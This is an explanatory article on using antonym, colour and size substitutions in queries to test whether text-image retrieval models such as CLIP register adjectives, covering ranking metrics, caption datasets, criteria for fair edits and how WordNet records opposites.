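# Antonym, colour and size substitution as a test of text-image retrieval

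## How text is matched to images, and what altering a query tests

Text-image retrieval is the task of searching a collection of images, called the gallery, for the one described by a piece of text, called the query. A retrieval system scores each image in the gallery on how well it matches the query, then ranks the images from highest score to lowest. To test such a system, researchers usually take captioned photographs, use a caption as the query, and check how high its own photograph, called the target, ranks.

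A picture's high rank does not show which words in the query mattered. If the gallery contains only one picture of a bus, the query "a large red bus" will find it even if the scores depend only on the word "bus". Attribute substitution is a simple way to test whether the adjectives matter too. An attribute is a property that a caption gives to an object, such as its colour, size or age. The tester changes the query's meaning by replacing one attribute word, turning "a large red bus" into "a small red bus" or "a large blue bus", and runs the altered query on the same gallery. If the results stay the same, the adjective probably had little effect on the scores.

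### From a caption to a ranked list

Most systems that search very large collections are dual encoders, which consist of two neural networks that work separately. One converts an image into an embedding, a list of often several hundred numbers, and the other converts a text into an embedding of the same length. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP learned from 400 million images paired with text by predicting which caption goes with which image. *CompoSET* (2026), a benchmark of single edits that include colour changes, includes CLIP and newer dual encoders such as SigLIP 2 and MetaCLIP 2.

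The usual measure of likeness between two embeddings is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the dot product (the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists), and ‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For example, if the embeddings are u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), the dot product is 12 + 12 = 24, both lengths are 5, and the cosine is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96. Doubling u to (6, 8) leaves the cosine at 0.96, because the cosine depends only on direction. It ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction.

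Retrieval with a dual encoder then takes four steps:

1. Embed every image in the gallery once and store the embeddings.
2. Embed the query.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between the query and each stored image.
4. Sort the images by that score.

Take a gallery of three images and three queries, with invented scores:

| Image | "a large red bus" | "a small red bus" | "a large blue bus" |
|---|---|---|---|
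| A: red double-decker | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| B: red minibus | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| C: blue double-decker | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.34 |

For "a large red bus", the order is A, B, C, with image A as the target. Changing the size word puts the minibus first, and changing the colour word puts the blue bus first. In both cases image A drops to second place, as it should. If "a small red bus" had instead produced scores of 0.32, 0.30 and 0.26, the order would still be A, B, C, and someone who asked for a small bus would get the double-decker.

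An image's score and rank also don't always change together. If the altered query had given 0.31, 0.30 and 0.25, image A's score would have fallen, but it would still have ranked first. A target image can even rise in rank while its score falls, if the scores of the images above it fall more, as Lymperaiou, Manoliadis and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards explainable evaluation of language models on the semantic similarity*. Their paper is the source of the best-known substitution rules. Their experiment compared queries with written descriptions of the images rather than the images themselves, but scores determine ranks in the same way in both cases.

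There is some reason to suspect in advance that a dual encoder will give adjectives less weight than nouns, and it lies in the training. Miech, Alayrac and colleagues (2021), in *Thinking Fast and Slow*, write out a standard objective. For an image x with embedding f(x) and its caption y with embedding g(y), training lowers the quantity

−log [ e^(f(x)·g(y)) / ( e^(f(x)·g(y)) + Σ e^(f(x′)·g(y′)) ) ]

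where the sum runs over a sample of mismatched images and captions. The quantity shrinks as the true pair's score rises above the scores of the mismatched pairs. But a mismatched caption drawn at random will seldom describe another bus. It will describe a kitchen or a dog, and the noun alone is then enough to tell the two apart. Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, argue along these lines about word order and composition: a model has little incentive to learn what the objective does not reward. The argument plausibly extends to "large" and "red", but that is a guess about the outcome of training, and substitution tests exist to check it.

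### Models that process text and image together

A dual encoder processes the text and the image separately and compares them only at the end, so the text network has to represent "large", "red" and "bus" in one list of numbers without access to the image. A cross-attention model takes the query and one image together, compares each word with all locations in the image, and produces a score for that pair. In principle, this lets the model relate "red" to the part of the image where the bus is. *Retrieve Fast, Rerank Smart* (2021) gives "two dogs and one cat" as an example of a query where a model that processes text and image separately may fail to match the numbers to the right animals.

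Cross-attention models need much more computation than dual encoders. To run 1,000 queries on 5,000 images, a dual encoder computes 6,000 embeddings and then makes a large number of very fast comparisons, while a cross-attention model has to process all five million pairs. *LoopITR* (2022) describes the same trade-off between the finer matching that joint processing allows and the fast search that precomputed embeddings allow. Many systems therefore combine the two, using the dual encoder to pick a short list and the cross-attention model to re-order it. Miech and colleagues report that this combination is more than a hundred times faster than cross-attention alone, and more accurate. Greater accuracy on ordinary captions does not show that the finer matching extends to adjectives, because the noun may be enough to match those captions to the right images.

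### Recall@k and mean reciprocal rank

Recall@k and mean reciprocal rank each reduce many ranked lists to one number. Recall@k is the share of queries whose target is among the first k results. *VSE++* (2017) applies it both from caption to image and from image to caption. Mean reciprocal rank is the average, over all queries, of 1 divided by the target's rank, so a target in first place scores 1, in second place 1/2 and in third place 1/3.

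Suppose the targets of four queries are ranked 1, 2, 4 and 20. Recall@1 is 1/4, or 25%, and Recall@5 and Recall@10 are both 3/4, or 75%. The mean reciprocal rank is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.05) / 4 = 0.45.

Neither measure reflects every effect of altering a query. If the second target drops from rank 2 to rank 5, Recall@5 does not change. If the last target drops from rank 20 to rank 40, neither recall figure changes, and the mean reciprocal rank falls only from 0.45 to about 0.444. Large rank changes far down the lists can therefore have little or no effect on the averages.

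Both measures also credit only one designated image per query. A gallery may hold several photographs that fit "a red bus on a city street", but a system gets no credit for returning any of the others. Hendriksen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Granularity and Model Robustness for Image-Text Retrieval*, criticise this kind of matching because it ignores partial overlaps in meaning. The problem is worse with altered queries, since nobody wrote "a small red bus" for any image in the gallery. The tester therefore keeps the original target and records how its rank changes.

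### The caption collections

Three collections supply most of the captions and images for these tests.

- COCO, short for Common Objects in Context, pairs each photograph with five captions by different people, and the version that Hendriksen and colleagues use has 123,287 images and 616,435 captions.
- Flickr30k, which Young, Lai and colleagues, in *From image descriptions to visual denotations*, introduced, has 31,783 images and 158,915 captions, with a focus on people in everyday activities.
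- Visual Genome, by Krishna, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Visual Genome*, covers some 108,000 images, all of them also in COCO, with an average of 42 short descriptions of separate regions per image and labels for attributes such as the yellow of a fire hydrant.

The way people wrote these captions affects which words a tester can change. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *Microsoft COCO Captions*, asked annotators to describe all the important parts of the scene, leave out unimportant details and use at least eight words. One of the resulting captions, "A large bus sitting next to a very tall building", has two size words to replace. Hendriksen and colleagues count an average of 0.76 adjectives per caption in COCO and 1.14 in Flickr30k, so at least about a quarter of COCO captions have no adjective. Chen and colleagues also found that people agree much better on nouns than on adjectives.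 Someone who sees an elephant will nearly always mention it, but only some annotators will use a word like "bright", so a caption that does not call a bus large is weak evidence that the bus is small.

### Edits that should change the result and edits that should not

Researchers alter queries for two opposite purposes, and the same figure can be good news in one case and bad news in the other.

A typing error, a synonym or a paraphrase does not change which picture the user wants, so a model fails the test if its ranking changes. Tran and Rossetto tested edits of this kind on several versions of CLIP, with 190 search queries and roughly a million still frames from videos. Synonyms and paraphrases left very little overlap between the old and new lists of results. Even adding a full stop to the end of the query changed the rankings somewhat.

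Substituting an attribute changes what the query describes, so it should match the original target image less closely. Lymperaiou and colleagues expect the altered query's embedding to move away from the target and all the ranking measures to drop perceptibly. Correct treatment of the adjective should therefore lower Recall@k, even though a lower score normally indicates a problem. A steady score suggests that the model is not registering the change, whereas it would suggest robustness if the edit were a typing error.

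The distinction is older than its use with images. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, call the two faults oversensitivity and overstability. An oversensitive model treats inputs with the same meaning as different, while an overstable model treats inputs with different meanings as the same, for instance a sentence about Tesla moving to Chicago in 1880 and one about Tadakatsu moving there in 1881. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) sets out a general scheme for testing language models, including an "invariance test" for edits that should not change the output and a "directional expectation test" for edits that should change it in a particular way. Neither test needs correct answers for the edited inputs, because the tester compares the model's output before and after the edit. This is convenient for attribute substitution, because the tester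 can check whether a large red bus drops in score or rank when the query asks for a small one, even if the gallery has no small red bus.

The same model can overreact to paraphrases and barely react to reversals of meaning. In *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, Niu and Bansal (2018) edited the messages sent to a computer-support chatbot and scored its replies by how well their technical verbs matched those in the real replies. On unedited messages, the chatbot scored 5.94 out of 100. Machine-made paraphrases, which should have made no difference, lowered the score to 4.25. Antonyms, such as "uninstall" for "install", should have led to different replies, but the score was 5.85, which was not a statistically significant change. Passing a synonym test is therefore no evidence that a model handles antonyms, and a model that reacts to an antonym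 may react to any new word.

Papers in this field often call altered queries "adversarial", which for attribute substitution usually means only that they are deliberately difficult. In computer vision the word originally described images with a little added noise, invisible to people, that made a classifier give the wrong label. Jia and Liang used it for a deliberately difficult test, in which they added distracting sentences to the passages that reading-comprehension systems had to answer questions about. The average score of sixteen systems fell from 75% to 36%. Lymperaiou and colleagues replace words by fixed rules, without consulting the model's answers, whereas an attacker would search for the wording that causes a particular model the most errors.

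A tester can use an altered text as a new query, ranking the gallery again and recording how far the original target has moved. The tester can also use it as an alternative to the true caption (a "hard negative" or "foil"), scoring one image against both texts and checking whether the true caption scores higher.

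## What makes an altered query a fair test

An altered query is only as informative as the edit behind it. If a tester changes "a large red bus" to "a big red bus" and the ranking stays the same, the system has done nothing wrong. If the edit leaves a grammatical mistake and the ranking moves, the mistake may be the cause. Lymperaiou and colleagues therefore set three requirements for an edit:

1. It must reverse the meaning of something salient, that is, something prominent in what the query describes.
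2. It must change one such thing at a time.
3. It must leave a linguistically correct sentence.

Adjectives suit these requirements well. Many have an obvious opposite or alternative, and a program can usually swap one for another without changing the rest of the sentence. Verbs are harder to replace because a new verb often needs a new object. Changing "ride" to "drink" in "a man can ride a bus", for example, would mean changing "bus" too.

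### Small in words, large in meaning

Lymperaiou and colleagues call such an edit "non-minimal", which is confusing because most other work on altered captions calls for minimal edits. *VALSE* (Parcalabescu, Cafagna and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of true and false captions, requires the false caption to differ minimally from the true one. *HNC* (Dönmez, Tilli and colleagues, 2026), a large collection of false captions for training, describes its captions as "minimally contradictory" to the image.

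The two camps are measuring different things. One counts the words that change, and the other judges how far the meaning moves. Lymperaiou and Stamou (2025), in *Conceptual Contrastive Edits in Textual and Vision-Language Retrieval*, the follow-up to the 2022 paper, make this clearer when they call for "semantically non-minimal word-level interventions". Four edits of "a large red bus" show that the two measures are independent:

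| Altered text | Words changed | Change in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "a big red bus" | 1 | almost none |
| "a large crimson bus" | 1 | slight |
| "a small red bus" | 1 | large |
| "a sizeable scarlet coach" | 3 | slight |

Only "a small red bus" suits the test. An altered query has to change the meaning a lot, so that the score should change, while changing the wording little, so that the attribute is the only plausible cause of that change.

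Researchers disagree about how far the meaning should move. *Defoiling Foiled Image Captions* (2018) uses data in which adjectives are replaced with similar ones, while Lymperaiou and Stamou want the most dissimilar word of the same part of speech. Both kinds of edit are legitimate, but they support different conclusions. If a model can't tell "large" from "small", that is a serious finding because the test is easy, but a model that passes may still confuse red with orange, which only a subtler edit would reveal.

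Papers disagree less about how small the change can be. Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Composition Break?*, replace an attribute only with another of the same category, such as one colour with another, and exclude pairs that look alike, such as gray and silver. *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (2026) rules out synonyms and requires the new phrase to be about as specific as the old one.

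### What each requirement prevents

The first requirement is that the edit reverse the query's meaning. Replacing "large" with "big" barely changes the meaning, so it would be unfair to call a model insensitive for not responding to that edit. Red has no opposite in the way that "large" does, so Lymperaiou and colleagues accept a clearly different colour instead.

The altered adjective should also be salient, because some adjectives in a caption contribute little or nothing to the picture. In *Probing Conceptual Understanding of Large Visual-Language Models*, Schiappa, Claypoole and colleagues (2023) sorted the adjectives in COCO captions by hand, keeping visual ones such as "red" and "young" and dropping "hungry" and "thirsty". A hungry dog and a well-fed dog may look the same in a photograph, so a system that returns the same image for both descriptions has made no visible error.

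Changing one attribute at a time lets the tester identify which word caused the result. If "a large red bus" becomes "a small blue bus" and the target drops from first place to tenth, the colour change alone may have caused the drop. The tester would then wrongly conclude that the model is sensitive to size.

The third requirement is correct language. Without it, a tester can credit a model with reacting to a reversal when it has only reacted to bad grammar, which is the opposite of the error the first requirement guards against. Tran and Rossetto saw CLIP's rankings shift after they added a full stop, and a wrong article or a misspelt colour is a larger disturbance.

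### The new sentence must be false of the picture

All three requirements concern only how the new sentence relates to the old one, so an edit can meet them all and still describe the target image correctly.

Suppose a photograph shows a black-and-white dog, and its caption is "a black dog on a sofa". The edited query "a white dog on a sofa" reverses the colour, changes only one attribute and is good English. But it describes the photograph about as accurately as the original caption does, so it is reasonable for a system to still rank the photograph first.

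A second photograph shows a red car and a blue car, with the caption "a red car on a street". The altered query, "a blue car on a street", is also entirely true of this image. The two sentences seem to conflict only if the reader assumes that they describe the same car. The target image should therefore stay near the top of the results, and a steep drop in rank would be an error.

Testers have found several ways to catch such cases. One is to treat a mixed colour as a single value, as in an example pair in *HNC* that replaces the whole phrase "black and white" with "gray". Another is to consult a scene graph, a structured record of the objects in an image, their attributes and the relations between them. Visual Genome supplies one for each image. Gandhi and colleagues reject any replacement that the full scene graph already supports, so "white" cannot replace "black" if an annotator recorded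 the dog as both. They also leave out objects that a caption could not identify uniquely, such as one of two doors. *CREPE* (2022), a benchmark that also builds false captions from scene graphs, applies a similar check to negated attributes. It changes "a red car" to "a car that is not red" only if no other car in the image fits the new description.

Scene graphs help, but they are incomplete, so a dog may be white even if the graph doesn't record it as white. Dönmez and colleagues had this problem with relations between objects, where missing relations led to supposedly false captions that did not contradict the image.

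Comparing the two sentences by computer also has limits. Parcalabescu and colleagues used a language model trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another. They illustrate the possible labels with the caption "A mother scolds her son". "Encourages" contradicts "scolds", so the new caption should be false. "Talks to" follows from "scolds", so the new caption is still true and useless as a test. "Camps with" is neutral, because the mother might be scolding her son on a camping trip, so someone has to look at the picture. For captions about actions, the label "follows from" was wrong in up to 97% of the cases they checked by hand. They stopped filtering those captions with the model because it would have removed many good ones.

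After automatic filtering, three annotators looked at each image with its two captions, without knowing which was the original. A pair passed if at least two of them judged that only the true caption fitted. About 12% of the pairs failed, even though they had already passed the automatic filter. These captions tested things like counting, actions and spatial relations rather than adjectives, so the failure rate for colour or size edits may differ.

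Altered queries that are still true of their target images can noticeably distort a result. Suppose 120 of 1,000 altered queries have this flaw. A perfect system would not demote those 120 images, but a tester who expects every target to fall will count the 120 correct responses as failures and report that the system ignores at least 12% of the edits.

### The new sentence should be plausible

Changing the caption "a dog running on green grass" to "a dog running on orange grass" meets all three requirements and makes the caption false of the picture. The altered caption is still a poor test, because orange grass hardly exists.

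An altered phrase such as "orange grass" is odd in itself, so a lower score may reflect the unusual combination of words rather than a mismatch with the photograph. When a model chooses between the true and altered captions, it may even pick the right one without using the image. The right response to the altered query is also unclear. Someone who types "orange grass" may have made a slip, or may mean dry grass in evening light, and returning a picture of ordinary grass would then be reasonable.

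Whether an edit is plausible depends on the adjective and the noun together. Orange is a plausible colour for a car or a sofa, but not for grass. "Brown grass" would be a better edit of this caption, since grass is often brown. Dönmez and colleagues give "black dog" as a good replacement for "brown dog" because both are equally believable, and "a purple dog" as the sort of phrase a program produces when it picks colours without restriction. *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* uses the example of replacing "a brown horse" with "a white horse".

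There are two common ways to automate this judgement. The first is to count how often people have used the adjective with the noun. The strict version of *HNC* allows only combinations that occur in the scene graphs, which excludes phrases like "the ground is scrambled" but leaves fewer options. The second is to compare the probabilities that text-only language models assign to the two sentences. Gandhi and colleagues do both. For attributes, they keep an edit only if the average natural log-probabilities of the two sentences differ by at most 5, so neither sentence may be more than about 150 times (e⁵) as probable as the other.

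The case for requiring an altered query to be plausible is weaker than the case for requiring it to be false. An implausible edit is usually a very large change, so a model that doesn't react to "orange grass" has missed something obvious. In another part of their benchmark, Schiappa and colleagues used unlikely relations between objects to see whether models stay confident in the true description when the alternative is absurd. The main problem is interpreting a reaction. A drop in score after "brown grass" probably means the model has registered the colour, but a drop after "orange grass" could also mean it is reacting to an unusual phrase. Implausible edits are therefore better for exposing failures than for demonstrating success.

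### Three difficult edits from the 2025 follow-up

Lymperaiou and Stamou print examples of their edits, and some of them break the rules of the earlier paper.

In one altered query, "several young people sitting on a rail above a crowded beach" becomes "several old people sitting on a rail above a uncrowded beach". The article is wrong, so the query fails the requirement of correct language. If the photograph drops in the ranking, part of the drop may come from "a uncrowded", and the tester will overestimate how well the model handles "crowded". A program can easily change "a" to "an", or use "deserted", which needs no new article. A tester who has to use the faulty queries could estimate the error's effect by running the original caption with only the article wrong, as "an crowded beach", and measuring how much the score changes.

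The second example is "the soft rock fell from the cliff", with "soft" in place of "hard". Taken literally, it meets the second and third requirements because it changes one attribute and is grammatical. It also replaces a word with its opposite, but hardness was probably not salient in the original, since a photograph of a falling rock seldom shows how hard the rock is. The sentence is also implausible, and "soft rock" more commonly means a kind of music.

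If the picture can't show whether the rock is hard or soft, a steady ranking may be the right response to this edit, and the tester would be wrong to conclude that the model ignores adjectives. A falling score would be no easier to interpret, because it might reflect the odd phrase or the musical meaning. Lymperaiou and Stamou are therefore too quick to cite this example as a surprising case of rankings staying almost the same after an edit that makes the sentence conflict with common sense.

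The third difficulty is that Lymperaiou and Stamou, by default, change every word of the chosen kind in a caption, because they want the largest possible contrast. When they take colours from a long standard list, "a wet black dog is carrying a green toy through the grass" becomes a sentence about a "wheat dog" and a "hotpink toy". This breaks the requirement to change one attribute at a time, so if the target ranks lower, nobody can tell whether the dog or the toy was responsible. Captions with more adjectives also receive bigger edits, so a comparison between types of caption partly measures how many words changed.

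Changing every adjective in a query can produce one that still describes the original image. Replacing both adjectives in "a tall man beside a short man" with their opposites gives "a short man beside a tall man", which describes the same photograph. A tester would expect the retrieval score to drop sharply, when it should not drop at all.

Lymperaiou and Stamou were aware of the problem and also ran versions that change only one word per caption. To compare these with the versions that change many, they calculated an effect per word by dividing the relative change in Recall@1 by the total number of words changed, then multiplying by 100,000 to make the figures readable. If each changed word had the same effect and the effects added up, both versions would give the same figure.

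To measure what a single adjective contributes, a tester has to change only that adjective. Changing several words and dividing the effect by their number gives a different result. The comparison covers 22 text-only models, which had to match one caption of a Flickr photograph to the other captions of the same photograph. In all 22 models, the effect per word was larger for single edits with colours from the long list, but smaller for single edits with antonyms. For all-distilroberta, the effect per word was 3.52 for single colour edits and 2.80 for changing every colour, compared with 2.01 for single antonyms and 2.96 for changing every adjective that had one.

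Changing every adjective can still be a quick first check. If even that barely changes the scores, the model probably gives adjectives little weight, unless the effects of the changes cancel out. For many captions, changing every adjective is also the same as changing one at a time, because the captions in this experiment contain slightly under one adjective on average.

### Where the requirements conflict

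Requiring a strong reversal often makes the altered query less plausible. A program that picks the colour furthest from green may choose hot pink, and it will apply it to grass as well as toys. Some of Lymperaiou and Stamou's edits replace each adjective with a distant one from elsewhere in the dataset, which turns a red bikini into "a skater bikini". The change is large, but "skater" isn't the opposite of "red", or even a colour. It makes more sense to list the plausible values for the object first and then choose the one most different from the original. For grass that gives brown, and for a car it could be almost any colour.

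Making an altered caption plausible can also make it true, because the words that fit a caption best include words that are true of the picture. A language model asked to fill the gap in "a ___ table", where the original word was "wooden", might suggest "brown", which is also correct for most wooden tables. Gandhi and colleagues use language models to propose replacements. This is a good way to get natural sentences, but the replacements must then be checked against the scene graph. They also had three people judge a random sample of about 1% of the questions, who chose the intended caption about 94% of the time.

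An altered query should change only one attribute, though grammar may require changes to other words. Changing "a young man" to "an old man" also changes the article, which is acceptable because the article carries no information about the man. "A young boy" has no suitable counterpart. "An old boy" is grammatical but odd, and in British English it can mean a former pupil of a school. "An old man" reads well but replaces the noun too. Neither edit isolates age, so it is better to leave this caption out. The annotators who wrote the test captions for *HNC* were similarly told to skip an image if they could not produce a suitable true and false pair for it.

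After skipping, the remaining captions are no longer a random sample. They will contain more objects that come in many colours, such as cars and shirts, and fewer that don't, such as grass and bananas. A result from such a set applies to captions of that kind, and the tester should report how many captions were skipped.

### A checklist, with five edits of one caption

A tester can put five questions to every edit:

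1. Does it clearly change a visible attribute, so that the two descriptions could not both fit the same object?
2. Does it change only one attribute?
3. Is the new sentence correct English?
4. Is the new sentence false of the target image, including everything in the background?
5. Would the new sentence be an ordinary caption for some other photograph?

Someone can answer the second, third and fifth questions from the text alone, and usually the first as well. The fourth always requires the picture or a good record of its contents.

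Suppose the caption is "a young man standing on green grass beside a red car". In the photograph, a man in his twenties stands on a lawn between the red car and a blue one that the caption doesn't mention.

| Edit | Clear change | One attribute | Correct English | False of the image | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "an old man standing on green grass beside a red car" | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
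| "a young man standing on green grass beside a crimson car" | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| "a young man standing on green grass beside a blue car" | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| "a young man standing on orange grass beside a red car" | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| "a old man standing on brown grass beside a white car" | yes | no | no | yes | yes |

Only the first edit is ready to use. The last one contains three usable edits, which the tester should run separately, with the article corrected. The fourth works if "orange" is changed to "brown". The sentences about the crimson and blue cars can't be used as reversals because both are still true of the photograph, but they could be used in the opposite kind of test, in which the target should keep its place in the ranking.

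## Replacing adjectives with antonyms, and the case of size

Altering thousands of captions requires a program that can supply the new words. The obvious replacement for an adjective is its opposite, or antonym, and Lymperaiou and colleagues take theirs from WordNet, Princeton University's database of English word meanings. How WordNet records opposites determines which adjectives a program can replace and explains some of the program's mistakes.

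### How WordNet records opposites

WordNet groups words with the same meaning into synonym sets, or synsets. "Big" and "large" share one, as Open English WordNet's *big • large* entry shows. WordNet links antonyms between individual words rather than whole synsets, so the opposite of "large" is "small" and the opposite of "big" is "little". *Sample usage for wordnet*, from the documentation of NLTK, a Python library for working with language, shows that asking a synset for its antonyms produces an error, while asking for the antonyms of the word "good" inside its synset returns "bad".

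The design follows the way people judge opposites. English speakers readily accept "heavy" and "light" as a pair, and perhaps "weighty" and "weightless", but they hesitate over "heavy" and "weightless", although the meanings are just as opposed. In word-association experiments, people usually respond to "good" with "bad" and to "bad" with "good". WordNet's *wngloss*, the glossary in its manual, accordingly defines direct antonyms as words that people associate because they occur together so often.

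Many adjectives have no direct antonym. WordNet links each of these to a word of similar meaning that does have one, and the glossary compares this structure to two wheels on an axle. The hub of each wheel is a synset containing a word with a direct antonym, the spokes are the similar words around it, and the axle is the link between the opposites. For example, "moist" is a spoke of "wet" and is linked to "dry" only through "wet", which makes "dry" an indirect antonym of "moist".

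"Huge" works the same way. Infoplease's *Synonyms of huge*, a copy of the WordNet entry, lists its neighbours as "large (vs. small), big (vs. little)". A program can therefore get from "huge" to "small" or "little" only if it follows the extra link.

| Adjective | Direct antonym | Opposite through a neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| large | small | not needed |
| big | little | not needed |
| heavy | light | not needed |
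| huge | none | small (through "large"), little (through "big") |
| moist | none | dry (through "wet") |
| ponderous | none | light (through "heavy") |

Direct antonyms may be harder for a model to distinguish than for a reader. "Large" and "small" occur in much the same sentences, and methods that infer a word's meaning from its surroundings typically have trouble telling opposites from synonyms. Replacing "large" with "small" may therefore have little effect on a model that learned from text, even though it changes the meaning greatly.

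### The procedure, step by step

Lymperaiou and colleagues look up an antonym for any adjective in the query and choose at random if WordNet returns several. In full, a program following this method has to do four things:

1. Label each word in the query with its part of speech and pick out the adjectives.
2. Look up the antonyms of each adjective.
3. If there are several, choose one at random. If there are none, leave the adjective alone.
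4. Put the antonym in place of the adjective and keep the rest of the sentence.

In the query "a young man with a huge umbrella beside a red car", the first step finds "young", "huge" and "red". WordNet links "young" directly to "old", but has no direct antonym for "huge" or "red". The result is "a old man with a huge umbrella beside a red car", so the program needs a fifth step to correct "a" to "an".

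This correction is needed more often than one might expect because, apart from a few common pairs such as "wet" and "dry", English forms most antonyms by adding a prefix such as "un-", "in-" or "im-". These prefixes all begin with a vowel, and many of the adjectives they attach to begin with a consonant, so "a" has to change to "an". One of Lymperaiou and Stamou's edits, for example, turned "a crowded beach" into "a uncrowded beach".

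Antonyms with a prefix may also test how a model handles prefixes. "Uncrowded" contains "crowded", and many language models split less common words into pieces, so the model may be processing "crowded" in both queries. Lymperaiou and Stamou suggest shared pieces as one reason why their text models barely react when "cat" becomes "cats". If the same is true of "crowded" and "uncrowded", a weak reaction would tell us more about how the model handles prefixes than about how it handles crowds. It would be sensible to report these pairs separately from pairs like "wet" and "dry".

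The words in an antonym pair also differ in how neutral they are. A road can be "ten miles long" but not "ten miles short", because "long" is the neutral word and "short" marks a departure from what people expect. The neutral word is usually more common, so replacing it with its antonym could affect a model's score through word frequency alone. Running the test in both directions, on captions with "long" and on captions with "short", would show whether it does.

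### Opposites of the wrong sense

Many adjectives have several senses, each with its own opposite. The opposite of "light" is "dark" for a colour and "heavy" for a weight. A program that picks at random will often get this wrong:

| Original phrase | Suitable opposite | Opposite of another sense |
|---|---|---|
| a light blue shirt | dark | heavy |
| a short man | tall | long |
| short hair | long | tall |
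| an old woman | young | new |
| an old car | new | young |

The usual way of writing the lookup makes such errors likely. Tutorialspoint, a programming tutorial site, gives example code that goes through every sense of a word and every synonym within each sense. Code of this kind collects all the opposites in one list without recording which sense each came from. Following links to neighbouring words adds indirect antonyms as well. *Word Relationships*, a guide to an older WordNet program, gives "fatty" as an indirect antonym of "light", by way of "nonfat". The link makes sense for yoghurt, but it could turn "a light jacket" into "a fatty jacket".

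Some of these mistakes only make the altered query odd. "A young car" is false of a photograph of an old car, but the phrase is as strange as "orange grass". Others are harder to notice. If the caption "a man in a light jacket" describes a thin black jacket, changing "light" to "dark" produces a natural caption that is still true of the photograph.

The noun often shows which sense of an adjective is meant. John Justeson and Slava Katz found in 1993 that "old" in the sense of "not young" frequently goes with nouns like "man", and in the sense of "not new" with nouns like "house". A program can therefore check which candidate antonym people combine with the noun. For "old car", it should choose "new", because "new car" is common in captions and "young car" is not.

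This check would not have helped with the jacket, because "heavy jacket" and "dark jacket" are both ordinary phrases. A program also can't rely on a short, fixed list of opposites for each adjective. Gregory Murphy and Jane Andrew found that people give different opposites for "fresh" depending on whether it describes a shirt or bread.

Sometimes the adjective is part of a fixed expression and has no opposite. A tall story, for example, is not the opposite of a short story. In captions, the most likely case is "hot dog", which a program that doesn't check for fixed expressions will turn into "cold dog". A program can easily skip these expressions, but someone has to list them first.

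### Adjectives with no usable opposite

Some adjectives identify what kind of thing an object is, such as "musical" in "a musical instrument". Instruments are not more or less musical in this sense, and according to the WordNet glossary, adjectives of this class have no antonyms. Adding "non-" doesn't give a specific opposite, since "a non-musical instrument" could be a scalpel or a thermometer.

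Some ordinary descriptive adjectives have no opposite. The compilers of WordNet found no good one for "angry". "Pleased" is the opposite of "displeased", but "displeased" is too weak for anger, so they created the artificial entry "not angry". A program that used this entry would change "an angry man" to "a not angry man".

Colours are the largest gap in WordNet's direct antonyms. WordNet lists "red" as similar to "coloured", whose opposite is "colourless", so a program that follows this indirect link would change "a red car" to "a colourless car". Having no antonym is better in this case, although the indirect route works well for "huge". A tester who allows indirect antonyms should therefore check the list of pairs before using it.

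Other adjectives have a clear opposite, but the difference may not be visible. "Heavy" and "light" are a standard example of direct antonyms, yet a heavy cardboard box and a light one usually look the same in a photograph. Schiappa and colleagues sorted adjectives one at a time, which is a reasonable start, but visibility also depends on the noun. It is easy to see that traffic or a coat is heavy.

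### Gradable and exclusive opposites

Logicians call "dead" and "alive" contradictory, because a fish that is not dead must be alive, and "large" and "small" contrary, because a bus can be neither. The linguist John Lyons objected that "contrary" is too broad a term, since nothing can be both a dog and a tree, yet nobody would call dogs and trees opposites. He thought the better distinction was whether the words allow degrees. "Large" and "small" are gradable, since "very large" and "rather small" are normal English. "Dead" is not, since people would say "very dead" only as a joke, if at all.

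"Open" and "closed" are mutually exclusive when they describe a door or an umbrella. Openness can vary in degree, as in "wide open", but a door open by a hand's width is still not closed.

Both kinds of opposites can make a caption false. If a bus is large, it isn't small, just as an open umbrella isn't closed. The difference is in how far people agree about where the boundary lies. For a gradable pair, one can write the rule with two thresholds:

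x is a large N if size(x) > L(N)

x is a small N if size(x) < S(N), where S(N) ≤ L(N)

An object of kind N, such as a bus, is large above L(N), small below S(N), and neither in between. Suppose one annotator calls buses large above 11 metres and small below 8, so a 10-metre bus is neither. A second annotator, who calls buses large above 9 metres, calls the same bus large, and a third, who calls buses small below 10.5 metres, calls it small. None of them has made a mistake. If the second annotator's caption, "a large bus", is changed to "a small bus", the third would accept the new caption as true.

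Judgments about mutually exclusive antonyms, such as "open" and "closed", seldom depend on the viewer's standards. Anyone who sees a photograph of a woman under an open umbrella will reject "a closed umbrella". These pairs are therefore the safest choice when a tester needs an altered caption that is clearly false, as long as the picture contains only one object of that kind. A building with an open window usually has closed ones too, so a caption changed to "a closed window" could still be true.

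A pair of gradable adjectives can still be suitable. A street can be very wet or slightly wet, but "a dry street" describes neither. A half-full glass is neither full nor empty, yet nobody would call a full glass empty. In practice, people need to agree on which adjective fits the photograph. For size and age, they are most likely to agree near the extremes, as with a giant pumpkin or a man in his eighties.

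WordNet doesn't record how extreme an adjective is. Its compilers considered including scales such as "huge, large, small, tiny", but estimated that at most 2% of the more than 2,500 groups of adjectives could be ordered this way, and left the scales out. A program can use WordNet to find that "huge" is similar to "large", but not that it is stronger.

### The lists of size words

Size is common in captions and has a small vocabulary, so Lymperaiou and colleagues handle it with two lists instead of a dictionary:

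- large, big, enormous, huge
- small, little, minor, tiny

The program replaces any word from one list with a random word from the other. Lymperaiou and Stamou use the same lists in the 2025 paper.

The lists avoid several of the problems above. They include "huge", which a search for direct antonyms would miss. They also limit the edit to words that usually concern size, so the edit cannot turn "short" into "long" or "light" into "dark". The eight words form only 16 pairs across the two lists, or 32 edits counting both directions, so a person can read every possible replacement in advance.

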